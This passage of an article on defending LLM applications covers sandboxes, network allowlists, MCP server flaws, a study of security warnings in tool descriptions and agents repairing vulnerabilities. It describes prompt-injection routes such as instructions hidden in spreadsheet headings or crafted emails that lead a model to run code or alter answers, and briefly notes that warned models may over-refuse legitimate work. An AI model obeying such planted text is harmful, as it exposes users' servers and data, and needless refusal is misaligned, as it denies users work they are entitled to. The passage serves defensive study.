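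Blocking outbound connections stops the code from sending data out, downloading more programs or contacting the inference server's internal sockets. It also stops the code from installing libraries as it needs them. The containers in the memory test shared a single 1.1 GB image because the models installed extra packages at run time. Without a network, the developers would have to include every library in advance.

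A common compromise is to permit a short list of domains. Anthropic warns that, by default, its sandbox software relies on the host name that the code supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so code may be able to disguise a connection to a host that isn't on the list. Inspecting the traffic prevents this but requires a more complicated proxy. Code could also leak data by uploading it to a permitted domain if the agent has an account there with broad permissions.

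### Protecting the surrounding software

None of this helps if a stranger can send commands directly to the gateway. The measures against LLM-ecosystem flaws are familiar: requiring a login on every endpoint that changes settings or runs code, using data formats that can't call functions, limiting access to internal ports to the machines that need it, and installing software updates promptly. These measures work regardless of how the model behaves, and they address the flaws behind most known break-ins.

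Some products leave much of the defence to the operator. According to its documentation, Langflow doesn't isolate users from one another, and its access controls are "designed for usability, not security enforcement". A company that offers Langflow to several customers therefore has to give each one a separate process, disk, network and database, and put a login in front of the container. This costs more than running one shared installation.

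Patches can be slow to arrive and can fail to remove the flaw. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Developers took an average of 37.3 days to publish a fix, and unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Of 41 fixes, four (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. One fix for a web-page converter blocked private network addresses, but a user pointed out that the developer had based the check on another project's code and inherited its weaknesses.

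Operators can't shorten the wait for a fix, but they can disable the affected feature or block access to it in the meantime. Updating quickly also risks installing a malicious release like those of LiteLLM, so installing the version named in an advisory is safer than automatically taking the newest one.

### How much can instructions to the model help?

Shi, Fu and colleagues also tested a text-only defence. In a sample of 1,856 MCP tools, only 7% of the descriptions sent to the model included any security guidance. In tests reported in July 2026, the researchers added guidance explaining what sensitive operation the tool could perform, which arguments an attacker might control, what types of flaw could result and when the model should refuse.

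The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on the real flaws, using ten known ways of persuading a model to ignore its rules. The prompts targeted 130 tools on 45 servers, and GPT-4o chose the tool calls. In half of the conditions, the model also had to recheck the user's intent, the tool and the arguments for each call. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Text added to the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
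|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| A warning matched to the tool | 6.69% | 0.04% |

These are large reductions for a defence that needs no change to the server's code, so it could help someone who depends on a server they can't repair. Having the model reconsider the call was more effective on its own than the best description, but it adds work for the model, which is already the slowest part of most requests.

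In the third row, a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw, so the text may have made the model more suspicious in general instead of helping it to recognise particular attacks. A more suspicious model might also refuse legitimate work, but the success rates cover only attacks, so they don't show how often that happened.

The test used only one model, which is now old, and the TicketOracle results varied widely between models. The vulnerable code also remains open to any attack that gets past the model or goes around it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise recommend treating prompt restrictions as a guardrail, not as the main security boundary.

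### Which layer stops which attack?

Suppose the developers of the spreadsheet app are considering all these measures. In the table, the sandbox runs on a server with no secrets or network access, and "ordinary measures" means logins, safe formats, private networks and updates.

| Attack | Fixed operations | Sandbox | Ordinary measures | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor requests the server's keys | Stop it | Stops it | No effect | May stop it |
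| A supplier hides an instruction in a column heading | Stop the code, but the answer may be wrong | Protects the server, but the answer may be wrong | No effect | May stop it |
| Generated code sends a malicious message to the inference server | Stop it | Stops it | Stop it | May stop it |
| A stranger exploits a flaw in the gateway's login | No effect | No effect | Stop it, once a fix exists | No effect |
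| An operator loads a malicious pickle file as a model | No effect | No effect | Stop it | No effect |

Fixed operations and the sandbox stop the same attacks here. Fixed operations are simpler to secure, because an attacker can't supply code that might escape, so the developers could use them for common questions and send only unusual ones to the sandbox. Neither protects the gateway, which attackers can find by scanning the internet, so an operator with limited time should probably update the gateway first.

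No defence fully covers the second row. A planted instruction can make the app report the maximum instead of the average, and this would pass through every layer as a normal request. Showing the visitor which operation and column the app used would at least let them notice the change.

### Can AI agents repair these flaws?

Ma and colleagues tested whether coding agents could fix the flaws in LiLCVE. They paired five repair agents, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. Each agent received a description of the flaw but not the official fix. A repair counted only if the software still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions. Pass@1 is the share of flaws repaired this way.

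Across the 20 combinations, Pass@1 averaged 25.8% for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points lower than for LLM-ecosystem flaws. The paper also reports a 15.5-point gap with conventional software, but that comparison is weaker because it appears to rest on seven published scores. Six of them come from SWE-bench, which tests repairs of ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities specifically.

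The choice of model made a bigger difference than the class of flaw. Pass@1 for LLM-in-the-loop flaws averaged about 10% with GPT-4o and 36% with GPT-5.2-Codex. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws (54%) and a similar share of LLM-ecosystem flaws (56%). Newer models would probably do better.

That combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code or expressions, where the sink is usually an obvious call to `exec` or `eval`. It repaired only 2 of the 7 flaws involving generated queries and 2 of the 7 involving tool calls. The official fixes changed a median of 43 lines for LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 14 for LLM-ecosystem flaws.

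Among the patches from failed repairs, 72.3% passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. Patches that left an attack working were more common than patches that blocked it but broke a normal function.

In LlamaIndex, an attacker could create files on the server by getting the model to write SQL that attached another database (CVE-2024-12911). The agent added a filter for dangerous words, which also made the app reject harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is worded. Developers who accept an agent's patch should therefore check whether it blocks the dangerous action or only filters the text, as well as whether the original attack now fails.

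### Who should make the code safe?

Framework maintainers generally regard code execution as a feature that app developers must confine. In its *Security policy*, LangChain advises developers to assume that a model may do anything its credentials permit. It recommends narrow permissions and sandboxes, preferably together. Its *Shared responsibility model* makes customers responsible for securing the laptops and servers where they run its software.

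As of December 2026, LangChain's rules for reporting flaws follow the same principle. A prompt injection counts only if it exploits a vulnerability in the framework's code, and running code that a developer supplied is "expected behavior". The older *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February, excludes the `langchain-experimental` package as non-production software.

There is a good technical argument for this position. When LangChain's developers added warnings to two experimental functions that generate code, they explained in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* that proper sandboxing has to happen outside the Python process in which the package runs. Only the person who sets up the server can do that. The repeated escapes from PandasAI's built-in sandbox support this argument.

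The dispute became public with CVE-2025-46059. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), an attacker could use a crafted email to run arbitrary code in an app that used LangChain's Gmail tools. LangChain disputes the entry, saying the problem came from user-written code that did not follow its security guidance. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) nevertheless lists a severity score of 9.8, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* lists no mitigation that meets Red Hat's criteria.

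LangChain has the stronger case. The Gmail tools bring in the attacker's text, but by LangChain's account the code that executed it was in someone else's program, so changing the Gmail tools wouldn't remove that code. An operator who sees the critical score can't fix the problem with an update and may not have the problem at all. The entry is right that reading email and running code are a dangerous combination.

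Researchers reply that developers tend to keep a framework's defaults. In 2026, the security company OX Security criticised the official software for building MCP apps, which starts a local server by running whatever command the app gives it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this an architectural decision, not a coding error. According to daily.dev's *RCE by design*, the researchers reported more than 30 RCE flaws in products that used this software, and ten of those flaws had received CVEs.

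Anthropic, which created MCP, considers the behaviour intentional and expects app developers to filter the commands. OX Security's researchers found that few developers add adequate filters, and they want the official software to permit only certain commands by default. Such a list would stop the simplest attacks, but many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript programs, and a list that permits those languages' interpreters would still allow any code to run.

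A safe default also protects users only if developers who build on the framework keep it. LangChain requires developers to set an option called `allow_dangerous_code` before its CSV agent will run Python. Langflow, which builds on LangChain, hard-coded that option to "on" in its own CSV component, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27966*. People who built apps in Langflow's editor therefore never made the choice LangChain intended them to make. Langflow 1.8.0 corrected this.

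Documentation doesn't settle every case either. Langflow describes itself as a code execution platform, yet NVD's *CVE-2026-9196* records a flaw in its assistant for building components. The assistant ran the model's Python on the server while checking it, before the user had approved it. Users had accepted that Langflow would run code, but not before they approved it.
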